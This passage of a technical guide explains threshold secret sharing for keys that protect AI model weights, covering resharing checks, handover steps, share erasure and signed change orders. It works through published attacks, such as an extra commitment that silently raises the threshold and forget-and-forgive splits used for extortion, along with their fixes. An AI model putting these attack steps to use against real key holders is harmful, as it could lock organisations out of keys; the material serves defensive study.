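In Breidenbach and colleagues' scheme, the old holders produce a single package in which each new share is encrypted to its recipient, in a form that lets others verify the encrypted contents. The new holders don't have to send any messages, so they can be offline during the change and can't block it with a false complaint.

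### One commitment too many

An old holder can pass both of Wong and Wing's checks and still make the key unusable. The security company Trail of Bits described the method in *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024). Its reviewers had noticed unusually cautious checks in Chainflip's software and wondered what would happen without them.

Suppose the new rule is 3-of-5, so each old holder should use a parabola and publish three commitments. Old holder 2 instead uses the cubic 62 + 8x + 2x² + 9x³ and publishes four commitments, 178, 13, 256 and 208. Every subshare matches the four commitments. The first commitment is the right one for the share of 62, so the check against the key passes too. But the new shares, 39, 95, 59, 71 and 77, lie on a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine. New holders 1, 2 and 3 compute 3·39 − 3·95 + 59 = −109, which is 85 modulo 97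 instead of 42.

One person has raised the threshold from three to four without the others noticing. A term in x⁵ would have raised it to six, but there are only five new holders. If the old holders then erased their shares, the key would be lost for good.

The remedy is to count the commitments and reject any list whose length differs from the new threshold. Wong and colleagues' formula multiplies a fixed number of commitments, so software that follows it exactly would reject old holder 2's subshares. The flaw appears in software that multiplies however many commitments it receives.

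Trail of Bits found ten vulnerable implementations, including the reference version of FROST, a widely used method of joint signing. All ten had the flaw in key generation, where several people create a shared key, and the reviewers found no vulnerable resharing software. They warn that the attack would do more damage in resharing, because the key may already control something valuable. A group can discard a bad new key and start again, but a developer that loses an established wrapping key loses every model that depends on it, except any that a server still has in memory or that the developer has backed up another way.

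Chainflip's software also checked that the commitments to the highest coefficients did not cancel out, because cancellation would have *lowered* the threshold. In the toy example, this coefficient is 2·5 − 2 = 8, and it would have been zero if old holder 2 had picked 10. With the much larger numbers used in practice, the chance of this is negligible even if some participants are malicious.

Software should also check the new holders' positions. Trail of Bits notes that numbering must start at 1, because a curve's value at 0 is the secret. In a redistribution, a newcomer at position 0 would receive the old shares, 52 and 62, as subshares and could compute the key alone. In the toy example, position 97 would have the same effect, because 97 is 0 modulo 97. Feldman's check would not catch this, because the subshares are computed correctly.

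### Other approval rules

The check against the key is the same for any new rule because it involves only the old shares. The subshare check must follow the new rule's formula. In the earlier example, where the key moved to four security staff and a two-person committee, old holder 1 wrote 52 as 30 + 22 and used the line 30 + 2x for the security staff. The commitments to 52, 22 and 2 are 343, 80 and 256. The first security officer's subshare, 32, should equal 52 − 22 + 2, so 16³² · 80 should equal 343 · 256, and both are 283. A committee member checks that 16²² is 80. The length check also still applies, since the new rule fixes how many commitments there should be.

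*Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes* generalises the whole protocol to linear schemes in this way. The protocol needs commitments that can be multiplied to give a commitment to the sum of their values. Feldman's and Pedersen's commitments have this property, but both rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, Feldman's to hide the secret and Pedersen's to detect cheating.

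*On Computational VSS for General Access Structures* (Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement for splitting a secret under a general approval rule. Its framework works with any commitment that hides its contents and can't be changed afterwards. One version uses only hash functions, which should resist quantum computers.

There are two obstacles to using it here. First, the framework covers only rules where no two groups that each fall short of a quorum together include every holder. This condition guarantees that if the dishonest holders are not a quorum, the remaining holders are. A 3-of-5 rule meets it, since two groups of two leave somebody out. The committee rule does not, because neither the four security staff nor the two committee members can open the key on their own, but the two groups together include all six holders. Any rule that requires approval from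 two separate departments also fails the condition, and the need for such approval is one of the main reasons to want something other than a plain threshold.

Second, the framework verifies that a dealer split a secret consistently, which matches the first of Wong and Wing's conditions. Newcomers can't multiply hash commitments to test the old shares against the key, so each old holder would need to prove separately, as in PIVOT, that the number they split matches their recorded share.

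## Switching from old shares to new ones without losing the key

An organisation can check every new share and still lose the key during the switch. Old and new shares don't combine, so if some holders keep only their old shares and others keep only their new ones, neither group may have a quorum. A handover should therefore work like a database *transaction*, a set of changes that either all take effect or all fail. In a bank transfer, for example, a transaction prevents a crash from taking money out of one account without putting it into the other. Holders should keep both shares until they can all see that the new ones work, and only then erase the old ones.

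### Forget-and-forgive

Aumasson and Shlomovits (2020), in *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures*, described how one participant could lock a group out of its key. The software they examined, which major organisations used to guard cryptocurrency, splits a signing key among several machines that sign payments together without assembling the key. It can also reshare the key to a new group, using Desmedt and Jajodia's steps with Feldman's check on the subshares.

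The flaw was in what each device did after checking its subshares. A device that received only valid subshares overwrote its old share with the new one, while a device that received an invalid subshare stopped and kept its old share. Both reactions were sensible given what each device had received, but an attacker could send valid subshares to some participants and invalid ones to others, so that part of the group discarded old shares that the rest still relied on. Aumasson and Shlomovits called this attack *forget-and-forgive*.

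*Multiple Bugs in Multi-Party Computation*, by Shlomovits and Aumasson, uses three holders whose shares add up to the key to illustrate how a refresh can lose it. Suppose A holds 10, B holds 20 and C holds 12, so the key is 42. To refresh the shares, C should send A and B two numbers that cancel out, such as 5 and −5. Instead, C sends A the 5 but sends B a number that fails B's check. A adds the 5 to get a new share of 15, then deletes the 10 and the 5. B aborts and keeps 20. The shares now add up to 47, and only C knows how far off that is, so C can demand a ransom.

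A single dishonest participant can carry out the attack, and in some cases so can an outsider who can corrupt selected messages on the network. Aumasson and Shlomovits listed three possible results: the owners can't reach their money, they lose it for good if they have no backup of the key, or, after enough rounds of resharing, the attacker extorts them. The attack doesn't contradict the security claims of GG18, the signing protocol that the software implemented.

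BNB Chain's *bnb-chain/tss-lib v1.1.0*, a security release of the affected library, fixed this by adding a final round in which the new holders send confirmations to both the old and the new group. Nobody saves anything to disk until all the other new holders have confirmed. An attacker who sends one bad subshare now makes the resharing fail for everyone, so all the old shares survive. As Aumasson and Shlomovits pointed out, one participant can still block the resharing.

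### A split that gets past the fix

The Dutch bank ING implemented this fix correctly in its own library for the same signing protocol, but the auditors it hired found that the fix was not enough (Kudelski Security, *Audit of ING’s Threshold ECDSA Library*, 2021).

In the paper's example, four holders, A to D, have a key that any three of them can use. They add a fifth, E, and keep the threshold at three. E is malicious but follows the protocol during the resharing, so all five receive correct new shares. In the final round, E tells A and B that the resharing succeeded, but tells C and D that it failed. A and B therefore erase their old shares, while C and D discard their new ones.

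The table shows the result with small numbers. The old shares lie on the parabola 42 + 10x + 3x² and the new ones on 42 + 5x + 7x², both modulo 97.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the curve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Old share | 55 | 74 | 2 | 33 | – |
| New share | 54 | 80 | 23 | 77 | 48 |
| What E reports | success | success | failure | failure | – |
| Share the holder keeps | 54 (new) | 80 (new) | 2 (old) | 33 (old) | 48 (new) |

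C and D each have one point on the old parabola, while A and B each have one on the new parabola. If A, B and C combine their shares, they get 3·54 − 3·80 + 2 = −76, which is 21 modulo 97 instead of 42. The only quorum that still works is A, B and E. Their multipliers are 5/2, −5/3 and 1/6, which are 51, 63 and 81 modulo 97, so they get 51·54 + 63·80 + 81·48 = 11,682, which is 42 modulo 97. The other four can't use the key without E, so E can blackmail them.

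Kudelski Security warned that the fix might make things worse. In the basic protocol, a newcomer only receives subshares, so E could not have split the group. The final round, however, lets every newcomer influence which shares the others keep.

The same thing could happen by accident. If E's confirmation reached A and B just before E's phone lost its connection, C and D might stop waiting and go back to their old shares. With a threshold of two, the group would have the opposite problem, because C and D could keep using their old shares, and so could anyone else who had kept one.

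The four honest holders could still use the key if C and D had kept their new shares, 23 and 77, because any three of A to D would form a new quorum. A device should therefore never delete a new share just because someone reports a failure.

### Why a shared record prevents the split

E succeeds by sending different messages to different people. The reliable broadcast channel that Wong and colleagues assume would prevent this. Kudelski Security noted that a trusted relay can easily provide such a channel, but sending a message to each person separately does not, since a dishonest sender can change it between recipients. The developers of *tss lib* leave reliable broadcast to whoever builds an application with their library, and suggest that participants compare hashes of the messages they receive. If A and C had compared what E sent them, they would have caught the lie before anyone erased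 anything.

They would still have had to agree on what to do next, and that agreement can fail in the same way. Hess (2023), in *Thesis tss-lib BitForge Remediation*, concluded that preventing forget-and-forgive in general requires full *byzantine consensus*, a procedure that brings honest participants to the same decision even if others lie. Hess was reviewing a version of the library maintained by a company called Thesis. To fix an unrelated vulnerability, Thesis had used the confirmation round to check an additional mathematical proof. This undermined the original protection, because a check in the last round can fail for one participant after another has already finished. Thesis added another round just for confirmation. In any handover, nothing that can fail should come after the message that allows people to erase their old shares.

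A small group of colleagues can get most of the benefit of consensus from one signed document. It lists the new holders, the approval rule, a hash of the published commitments and the test results, and it takes effect only when every new holder and every continuing holder has signed it. If E refuses to sign, nobody erases their old shares, which still work. If E signs but shows the signature only to A and B, they can forward the complete document to C and D, who can check E's signature. The group can then disregard any report of failure from E.

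This works only if C and D wait. Once holders have signed, they can't safely go back to the old shares on their own, because the document may already be complete on someone else's device. They have to keep both shares until they see the complete document or the group cancels the handover. Before the group cancels, every old holder should confirm that they still have their old share. If A and B had erased theirs, they could not confirm this and would produce the complete document instead. Kondi, Magri and colleagues call the underlying goal *unanimous erasure* in *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, and study it for groups in which some devices are offline during a refresh.

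### The steps of a handover

| Step | What to check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the old shares | A quorum of old holders can decrypt a test file | The file doesn't open, so the group has a problem to solve before it moves anything |
| 2. Send subshares | Each sender split their true share, and published the right number of commitments | A new holder's check fails, and the group repeats the step without that sender |
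| 3. Store new shares | Each device saves the new share beside the old one, restarts, and compares the saved share with the commitments | The share has disappeared after the restart or doesn't match |
| 4. Sign receipts | All receipts give the same handover number and the same hash of the commitments | A receipt is missing, or two hashes differ because somebody sent two versions |
| 5. Test the new shares | Several new quorums decrypt a test file | The file doesn't open, or it opens only because devices used old shares |
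| 6. Sign the record | Everyone signs the same document and has a complete copy | A signature is missing, so everyone keeps both shares |
| 7. Erase old shares | Each holder has the complete record before erasing | A holder doesn't confirm the erasure |

The instructions for the library affected by the forget-and-forgive attack give a warning similar to the third step. They tell developers never to overwrite saved key data during a resharing until the software has delivered the final result. Ecosyste.ms reproduces these instructions.

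The test file should contain random bytes encrypted under the public wrapping key. That key should come from a system that encrypts real weight keys, so that the test also checks that the new shares match the key in use. A real weight key would be a poor choice of content for the test file, because the machine that combines the holders' results would see it.

During the test, continuing holders have both their old and new shares on their devices. If the software used the old shares without reporting it, a failed redistribution would look successful. Including a newcomer in every test quorum prevents this, since a newcomer has no old share. If there are no newcomers, each device has to report which set of shares it used.

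One successful test is not enough. In the earlier move from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5, the correct new shares were 48, 70, 11, 65 and 38. Suppose holder 4 has 69 instead of 65 and holder 5 has 48 instead of 38. Holders 1, 2 and 3 still recover the key, 42, and so do holders 3, 4 and 5, since 10·11 − 15·69 + 6·48 = −637. All five have now passed a test, but holders 1, 2 and 4, whose multipliers are 8/3, −2 and 1/3, get 128 − 140 + 23 = 11. An accident would almost never produce wrong shares that pass both tests, but a dishonest old holder could do so by sending people different versions of the commitments.

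Three tests are enough for a 3-of-5 rule if the same two people take part in each. Holders 1 and 2 decrypt the file with holder 3, then with holder 4, then with holder 5. The key and the shares of holders 1 and 2 fix the parabola, so each success shows that the share of the holder who joined them also lies on it. An *m*-of-*n* rule needs *n* − *m* + 1 tests, with the same *m* − 1 people in each.

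A dishonest new holder can sign a receipt, pass the tests and then delete the share. To be sure that *m* honest people have new shares when up to *d* holders are dishonest, the group therefore needs *m* + *d* receipts. Under a 3-of-5 rule, tolerating two dishonest holders requires all five receipts. If the organisation worries about only one, it can go ahead with four and rebuild the fifth share later, for example when a holder returns from leave.

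During the handover, systems can keep encrypting new weight keys under the same public key, and the old quorum can keep decrypting until the record is complete. But while both sets of shares exist, a thief can collect from either, so a deadline of a day or two seems sensible. If the group misses it and cancels, it should erase the new shares and subshares, then start again with new random curves and a new handover number, so that nobody counts a receipt from the abandoned attempt towards the next one.

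### A key lost by cryptographers

A group can also lose its key without any handover or attacker. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, lost the result of its 2025 election this way.

The association used the online voting system Helios, which encrypts the votes. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, and each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or fix the outcome. Turner reported in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that voting ran from 17 October to 16 November. Two trustees then uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost their private key, in what IACR (2025) called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could decrypt the result,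 so the association voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates.

Even experts in key management can lose keys. According to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the trustee who lost the key was Moti Yung, a co-author of the 1991 paper on mobile viruses that introduced the idea behind refreshing shares.

In its statement, IACR promised a 2-of-3 rule and a written procedure for trustees to follow before and during the election. The new rule gives up some protection, since two colluding trustees are now enough. A 3-of-5 rule would have kept the three-trustee requirement and tolerated two lost keys, but IACR would have had to find two more trustees.

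The loss delayed the association by a month, but a developer in the same position might lose its model. The trustees discovered the loss only when they needed the key, and a developer that rarely decrypts its weights could take much longer to notice.

### The odds of a lockout

Suppose each share is unavailable with a probability of 5% when the organisation needs it, because its holder is ill, has lost the device or has left, and that these events are independent. A 3-of-3 key works only if all three shares are available, so the chance of a lockout is

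1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

Under 2-of-3, at least two shares have to be missing, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%.

Under 3-of-5, at least three have to be missing:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%.

| Rule | Missing shares that cause a lockout | Chance of a lockout | Shares a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 14.3% | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.7% | 2 |
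| 3-of-4 | 2 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 3 |
| 3-of-7 | 5 | 0.0006% | 3 |

If a 3-of-5 group removes two departing holders without replacing them, it becomes a 3-of-3 group and its risk of a lockout rises about 120-fold, which is a good reason to bring in new holders promptly.

The calculation doesn't distinguish temporary absences, such as illness, from permanent ones, such as a share lost on a broken phone. Permanent losses build up if nobody checks for them. If each share has a 5% chance per year of disappearing unnoticed, then after three years each share has a 14.3% chance of being missing, and a 3-of-5 key has a 2.3% chance of being lost. If the holders test all their shares every year and rebuild the missing ones, the chance of losing the key over the same three years is about 0.35%.

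Share losses are not independent, because one event can affect several holders. They may all keep their shares on the same model of phone, and one faulty update could wipe them all. They may also work in one building, travel to the same conference, or resign together. A handover is especially risky because everyone runs the same resharing software on the same day and then deletes their old shares.

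Even a small risk of losing all the shares at once outweighs the risk of holders losing them separately. If there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys every share, the chance of losing a 3-of-5 key rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, and changing to 3-of-7 reduces it only to 1.0%. It helps more if holders use different kinds of device in different places, install updates on different days, and don't all erase their old shares within the same hour.

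Aumasson and Shlomovits also caution that splitting a key among several machines does not replace reliable backup and recovery. As a backup, a developer could encrypt each weight key a second time, under another wrapping key whose shares are held by different people in another office. An attacker could then target either group, so the second group needs an approval rule at least as strict as the first group's, and its own tests and handovers.

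## Making the old shares useless

A completed handover gives the new holders a working key, but the old holders' shares still work. After the toy example's move from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5, old holder 3 still has 72. If old holder 1 kept 52, the two of them can recover the key many years later by computing (3·52 − 72)/2 = 42, and use it to open even the models that the developer trained after they left.

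Every method that keeps the same key has this weakness, so its security depends on holders erasing their old shares. Sharma and Srivastava describe how, without erasure, an attacker who breaks into one server in each period finds all of that server's earlier shares on its disk and eventually has a quorum from a single period. In the earlier estimate for a 3-of-5 key, quarterly refreshes cut the chance of losing the key over five years from 33% to 0.3%. If the holders never delete their old shares, the chance goes back to 33%.

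### How many holders must erase

Desmedt and Jajodia state the condition using the *dual* of the old approval rule, which is the same rule with each "and" and "or" swapped. It is enough for the people who erase their shares to form a quorum under the dual, meaning that they include at least one member of every old quorum. For an *m*-of-*n* rule, at least *n* − *m* + 1 holders must erase, which leaves at most *m* − 1 old shares.

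| Old rule | Holders who must erase | Old shares that can safely survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3-of-7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 3 |

A leaver therefore doesn't have to cooperate. Under 3-of-5, a leaver's old share is useless once three of the other four holders have erased theirs. If two leavers keep their old shares, all three remaining holders have to erase theirs. A higher threshold also takes effect only once enough old shares have been erased. For a move from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5, two of the three old holders have to erase theirs.

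All the holders should erase their old shares, even though the condition requires only three of them to, because the minimum leaves no margin for mistakes. Suppose each erasure under a 3-of-5 rule has a 10% chance of failing, perhaps because a backup survives. If all five holders try to erase, the chance that three or more old shares survive is 0.9%. If one leaver keeps a share, the chance is 5.2%, and if two do, it is 27%. An organisation that redistributes after each departure, instead of waiting for the second, faces the 5.2% risk twice, or about 10% in total.

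For other approval rules, it matters who erases as well as how many. The earlier two-team rule required Ana or Ben, and Caro or Dev. The people who erase must satisfy its dual, which is both Ana and Ben, or both Caro and Dev. If Ana leaves with her number, it doesn't help for Ben to erase his, because the two numbers are the same. Caro and Dev must both erase theirs. Under the rule that required two of four security staff and one of two committee members, the people who erase must include three of the security staff or both committee members. If a committee member leaves and keeps the share, at least three security staff must erase theirs.

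### Subshares and other leftovers

A holder who erases an old share but keeps the subshares made from it can still recover the share. In the move to 3-of-5, old holder 2 sent out the subshares 72, 86, 7, 29 and 55. Any three of these recover the old share. The first three, for example, give 3·72 − 3·86 + 7 = −35, which is 62 modulo 97. Desmedt and Jajodia's condition therefore also covers subshares. Each person who erases must delete enough of the subshares they sent that the rest do not form a quorum under the new rule, which here means deleting at least three of the five.

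Suppose old holders 1 and 2 do this and keep only the values they sent to new holders 4 and 5. As in the earlier grid, combining the 47 and 29 they sent to holder 4 gives that holder's current share, 65. Combining the 95 and 55 they sent to holder 5 gives that holder's share, 38. Two people who have left can therefore recover two current shares, one short of a new quorum.

Desmedt and Jajodia's guarantee covers only old holders who are not in the new group. Suppose that, in the example, old holder 1 stays on as new holder 1, with a new share of 48. The pair then has three new shares, 48, 65 and 38, and can use the multipliers 5/3, −5/3 and 1 to recover the key, 42. Two people have recovered a key that requires three, although both met the minimum condition for erasure. Senders should therefore delete every subshare, along with the random coefficients that produced it.

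New holders should also delete the subshares they received. New holder 1 computed 48 from 60 and 72, so anyone who finds those two numbers can compute 48. This is dangerous once the next refresh makes 48 an old share.

Sharma and Srivastava also require a server to erase the random numbers inside its commitments and anything else from which the old share could be rebuilt. An attacker who learns the random number in a Pedersen commitment can remove it from the published commitment, leaving a Feldman commitment, which protects the share less well. In Breidenbach and colleagues' scheme, many people can keep the package of encrypted shares, so deleting a share achieves nothing if the device keeps the key that decrypts it. The device therefore needs to replace that key and erase the old one too.

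### Which mixtures of old and new shares are harmless

If the old rule is *m*-of-*n* and the new one is *m′*-of-*n′*, an attacker can have up to *m* − 1 old shares and *m′* − 1 new ones without being able to find the key. *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Threshold Sharing Schemes* contains a proof of this, but the theorem states only that these shares cannot "uniquely determine" the key. Taken literally, that is a weak guarantee, because it would still hold if the attacker had narrowed the key down to two candidates and could try both.

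The proof supports a stronger conclusion than the theorem, namely that every possible key fits the stolen shares in exactly one way. There are *m* + *m′* − 1 unknowns: the key, the *m* − 1 other coefficients of the old curve and the *m′* − 1 other coefficients of the new one. The thief's *m* + *m′* − 2 shares each give one equation, which is one too few. The proof then shows that if the key is known, the equations have exactly one solution for the other coefficients, and this step works equally well for a wrong key.

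Suppose a thief has old holder 3's share, 72, and the new shares 48 and 70. If the key were 0, the old line would have to be 24x and the new parabola 61x − 13x². If the key were 42, they would have to be 42 + 10x and 42 − 2x + 8x². Each of the other 95 keys also has exactly one such pair. The holders chose the coefficients at random, so all 97 keys remain equally likely to the thief.

This conclusion requires at least one member of the old quorum to have chosen coefficients at random and kept them secret. It covers only shares, not published commitments. The argument extends to any number of periods, because each additional curve adds as many unknown coefficients as the thief can have shares of it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, someone with two shares from each of 20 quarterly periods has 40 shares and still knows nothing about the key, provided the holders erased the data they used to make each new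 set of shares.

People who belong to both groups count once in each. Suppose Ana leaves a 3-of-5 group, Femi joins, and Ben, Caro, Dev and Eve stay. During the handover, an attacker who breaks into Ben's and Caro's devices gets two old shares and two new ones, which can't be combined to recover the key. Either Ana's old share or Femi's new share would give the attacker three shares of the same kind, which is enough. If Ana's share were also stolen, a security team that counted Ben and Caro only as new holders would see one exposed old share and wrongly conclude that the key was safe. Ben and Caro count only in the new group once they have erased their old shares, including any backups.

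### Deleting a share from a real device

A share is typically only 32 bytes long, but deleting it from a phone or laptop is difficult. The July 2025 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), finalised that September, distinguishes three methods. *Clearing* overwrites data using the device's ordinary commands. *Purging* makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable. *Destroying* also makes the device unusable.

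Clearing is unreliable on flash storage, which phones and most laptops use. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so the device spreads writes across its cells and keeps spare cells that the user can't address. When an app overwrites an old share with zeros, the zeros may go into different cells and leave the share intact. Overwriting repeatedly doesn't solve this, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times because it adds very little protection.

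Many devices have a built-in command that purges the whole device, but holders won't want to wipe their phones every quarter. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that erasing only part of a device is risky, since the data may have spilled into other areas. The practical alternative is *cryptographic erase*, in which the device stores only encrypted data and erases it by destroying the encryption key. A holder's device could encrypt each period's share under its own key, keep that key in a security chip, and delete it after everyone has signed the handover record. The key is no shorter than the share, so the device still has to erase 32 bytes, but they are in a known place in a chip built to erase them.

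Cryptographic erase works only if the device encrypted the share from the start and no copy of the encryption key survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it for devices with backups, unless the organisation is very confident about where the keys went. They add that this confidence is hard to get with encryption software, which typically keeps its keys in ordinary files. NIST's announcement of the final version lists new guidance on destroying keys, on keys managed outside the device, and on establishing trust in vendors' erase functions.

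Old shares probably survive most often in backups. If a phone copies its contents to a cloud account every night, the old share stays in that account after the app deletes it, and may return to the phone when its owner restores an earlier backup. The simplest remedy is not to back up shares. Holders can rebuild a lost share together, as described earlier, so a group with a few spare shares doesn't need separate copies.

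Some holders keep a printed copy of their share in a safe. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept only destruction, such as burning, for paper copies. They also point out that printer ribbons and drums can hold information, and that office equipment can have built-in storage. A photograph of the printout is another copy, often with a cloud backup.

Cryptographers have also designed methods that tolerate imperfect erasure. In *How to Protect Yourself without Perfect Shredding*, Canetti, Eiger and colleagues (2008) assume that an instruction to erase leaves almost all the data intact. They store each secret in a longer form that becomes useless once part of it is gone. In a simplified version, a device could store a share as a thousand random numbers that add up to it, so that completely erasing any one of them would hide the share. Their actual method is more elaborate because an imperfect erasure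 might leave traces of every number. It requires extra storage, but for one class of refresh protocols, it changes only how the devices represent the shares. It helps with traces left in flash storage but not with a backup, which is a complete copy.

### What evidence of deletion is worth

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish two checks. *Verification* establishes whether the erasing tool finished without errors, and *validation* decides whether the method was good enough for the data. An erasure can pass the first check and fail the second, for example when the tool overwrites every address on a flash drive but misses the spare cells. They recommend a certificate for each device that records its serial number, the method and tool, and who did the checks. But they note that an organisation that loses track of its devices cannot tell from its certificates whether it erased them all.

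Bartusek and Raizes (2024) point out in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion* that anyone who obtains a key share made of ordinary data can keep a copy. No certificate, screenshot or signed statement can show that no other copy exists. Such evidence can catch honest mistakes, such as forgetting an old laptop, but a dishonest person can produce it just as easily.

The best evidence that an old share is gone is that it never left hardware that won't export it. If an organisation has such a device back and has wiped or destroyed it, it can reasonably count that share as gone. The same applies to the old cards when it replaces a hardware card set. If a share was ever on paper or in an ordinary file and its holder had a motive to keep it, the organisation should assume the share still exists. It can then check whether it counts at least *n* − *m* + 1 shares as gone. If not, it needs a new wrapping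 key and perhaps re-encrypted weights.

Quantum physics offers stronger evidence of deletion, at least in theory, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it can destroy the information it held. Bartusek and Raizes split an ordinary secret into quantum shares. A holder deletes a share by measuring it, which also produces a certificate that the dealer can check. Even if an attacker eventually obtains enough shares for a quorum, the secret stays hidden as long as the shares without a valid deletion certificate don't form a quorum. This is close to Desmedt and Jajodia's condition, except that the dealer can check deletions instead of trusting holders to make them.

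The two researchers have one scheme that works for any approval rule, but it assumes that the attackers can't communicate with each other until they have deleted their shares. Another withstands an attacker who keeps collecting and deleting shares over time, but it works only for threshold rules. *Semi-quantum* schemes need less quantum equipment. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) describes one that splits a single random bit into two shares, one quantum and the other ordinary data. Both are needed to recover the bit, and anyone can check the deletion certificate. This is still far from a 3-of-5 scheme for a 256-bit key.

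### Refreshing without erasure

In *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) ask whether holders could refresh a key safely without deleting anything. They say it is easy to show that this is impossible with ordinary computers. A device that never erases data still contains everything it had in the first period, so an attacker who breaks into *m* devices, even years apart, can copy those records and recover the key as the original quorum would have.

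In their solution, the holders have quantum computers but exchange only ordinary data. It still assumes that, between one refresh and the next, the attacker compromises fewer holders than the threshold. It uses a *one-shot signature*, whose private key is a quantum state that can sign only one message. Presumably a holder can then use that key either to authorise decryption with the current share or to move on to the next period, but not both. A refresh would use up the old share, so nobody would have to trust its holder to delete it.

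The other ingredient is *witness encryption*, which encrypts a message so that anyone who knows a solution to a stated problem can decrypt it. Cojocaru and colleagues need a strong version that resists quantum attackers and in which anyone able to decrypt the message must know a solution.

One-shot signatures rest on demanding assumptions. According to *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* (2026), Shmueli and Zhandry found two ways to build them. One relies on an idealised black box that everyone can query. The other relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem and on indistinguishability obfuscation, the slow program-scrambling method that some evolving schemes also need. In practice, holders would also need machines that could preserve quantum states between refreshes, possibly for months.

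The basic construction protects the secret between uses, but a quorum must reconstruct the secret to use it. To avoid this, Cojocaru and colleagues add functional witness encryption, which reveals only the result of a chosen computation on the encrypted message. If the message is a wrapping key, the result could be the decrypted weight key.

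## Who can order a change of holders

Once the old shares are gone, the current holders control the key, and any quorum of them can give it to anyone they like. In the toy example's original 2-of-3 group, the shares are 52, 62 and 72. Holders 1 and 2 could split theirs using the lines 52 + 6x and 62 + 11x, and send the subshares to three outsiders. Doubling the first line and subtracting the second gives 42 + x, so the outsiders would hold 43, 44 and 45, and any two of them could recover the key, 42.

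Holder 3 could not detect this, because the share of 72 still works, the public key is the same, and the official group can still decrypt everything. Checking commitments would not help, because it tests whether the new shares recover the right key but does not show who received them.

This gives a dishonest quorum no new power, since holders 1 and 2 could already assemble the key and email it to the outsiders. But it also means that a board can't change who holds the key just by deciding to. If the board dismisses holders 1 and 2, they can go on using the key together. If it appoints a new holder and the existing ones ignore the appointment, the newcomer gets no share. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders can block a change, because the other two are too few to redistribute the key.

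A request to redistribute the key is a message asking several holders' devices to send subshares to certain recipients. Anyone who can forge that message can collect the key without stealing any shares. Signed instructions can stop somebody from tricking honest holders this way, but they can't restrain a dishonest quorum whose members can read their own shares.

### What a change order needs

A *change order* is a signed instruction to move the key to a named group under a named rule. It should contain:

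- the public wrapping key, to identify which key the holders should move
- a serial number, and a hash of the previous order
- the new approval rule
- each new holder's name and the public key of their device
- a date after which the order lapses

Each old holder's device checks the order and its signatures before sending any subshares.

The serial number stops an attacker from reusing an old order. Suppose order 7 names Ana, Ben, Caro, Dev and Eve as holders under a 3-of-5 rule, and by order 10 Ana, Ben and Caro have all left. Someone resends order 7, with its genuine signatures, to the current holders. Devices that check only the signatures would send subshares to the five people it names, giving three former employees a quorum of fresh shares. A device that stores the number of the last order it carried out, and accepts only the next number, will reject order 7.

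Restoring a device from a backup can undo this protection, because the backup contains an older number. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in CCF, Microsoft's software for running a shared service on computers that the service's owners don't trust. A CCF server that crashes rejoins the service under a new identity instead of resuming from its own disk, since somebody may have replaced the disk's contents with an earlier version. A holder's restored device could likewise join as a new device, and the other holders could rebuild its share.

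Whoever can sign orders to change the holders may also be able to take the key. Suppose the key has a 3-of-5 rule, orders need signatures from two of three directors, and the holders' devices obey any valid order automatically. A thief who steals two directors' signing keys can name five of their own devices as the new holders, and so get the key with two thefts instead of three. If a chief executive can sign orders alone, splitting the key does nothing to restrain them. The organisation should require at least as many well-protected signatures as the key requires shares, and should make each holder read and confirm the order before their device acts on it.

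The new holders' identities need checking too. If an attacker swaps Femi's public key for their own before the directors sign, the attacker receives Femi's share and every later check passes. Somebody who knows Femi should compare the key in the order with the one on Femi's device, preferably in person.

A signer can issue two different orders with the same number, both validly signed, and show them to different holders. The remedy is a log that every holder, the board and the auditors can read. CCF keeps its log as a *Merkle tree*, a structure in which one short hash depends on every entry. Its servers sign that hash at intervals, so a reader can later prove offline that an entry was in the log. A developer may not want to publish its holders' names, which would tell thieves whom to target, but it could publish the hashes and show the entries only to people who need them. A secret redistribution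 like the one above won't appear in the log, because the holders responsible have no reason to record it.

An order binds the holders only if each share is kept inside a device that its holder can neither read nor reprogram. The device helps decrypt when its holder approves, but releases subshares only on a valid order. Dishonest holders could still work together to unlock and copy weight keys, but they couldn't pass on the wrapping key, so whoever received the copies couldn't use them to decrypt models encrypted later. This shifts trust to whoever writes the device's software, and it works only for shares that have never been outside such a device.

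Widely used systems usually go a step further and have trusted hardware or a server make the new shares.

### CCF: members vote and the service issues shares

A CCF service runs on several protected servers, called nodes, whose operators can't read their memory. The nodes encrypt the service's records with a symmetric key called the ledger secret, which corresponds to a weight key. According to Microsoft, a wrapping key encrypts the ledger secret, and the service splits the wrapping key among its members under a *k*-of-*n* rule. If too many nodes fail at once, the members submit their shares and the hardware rebuilds the wrapping key. In normal operation nobody needs a share, because the nodes already have the ledger secret in memory.

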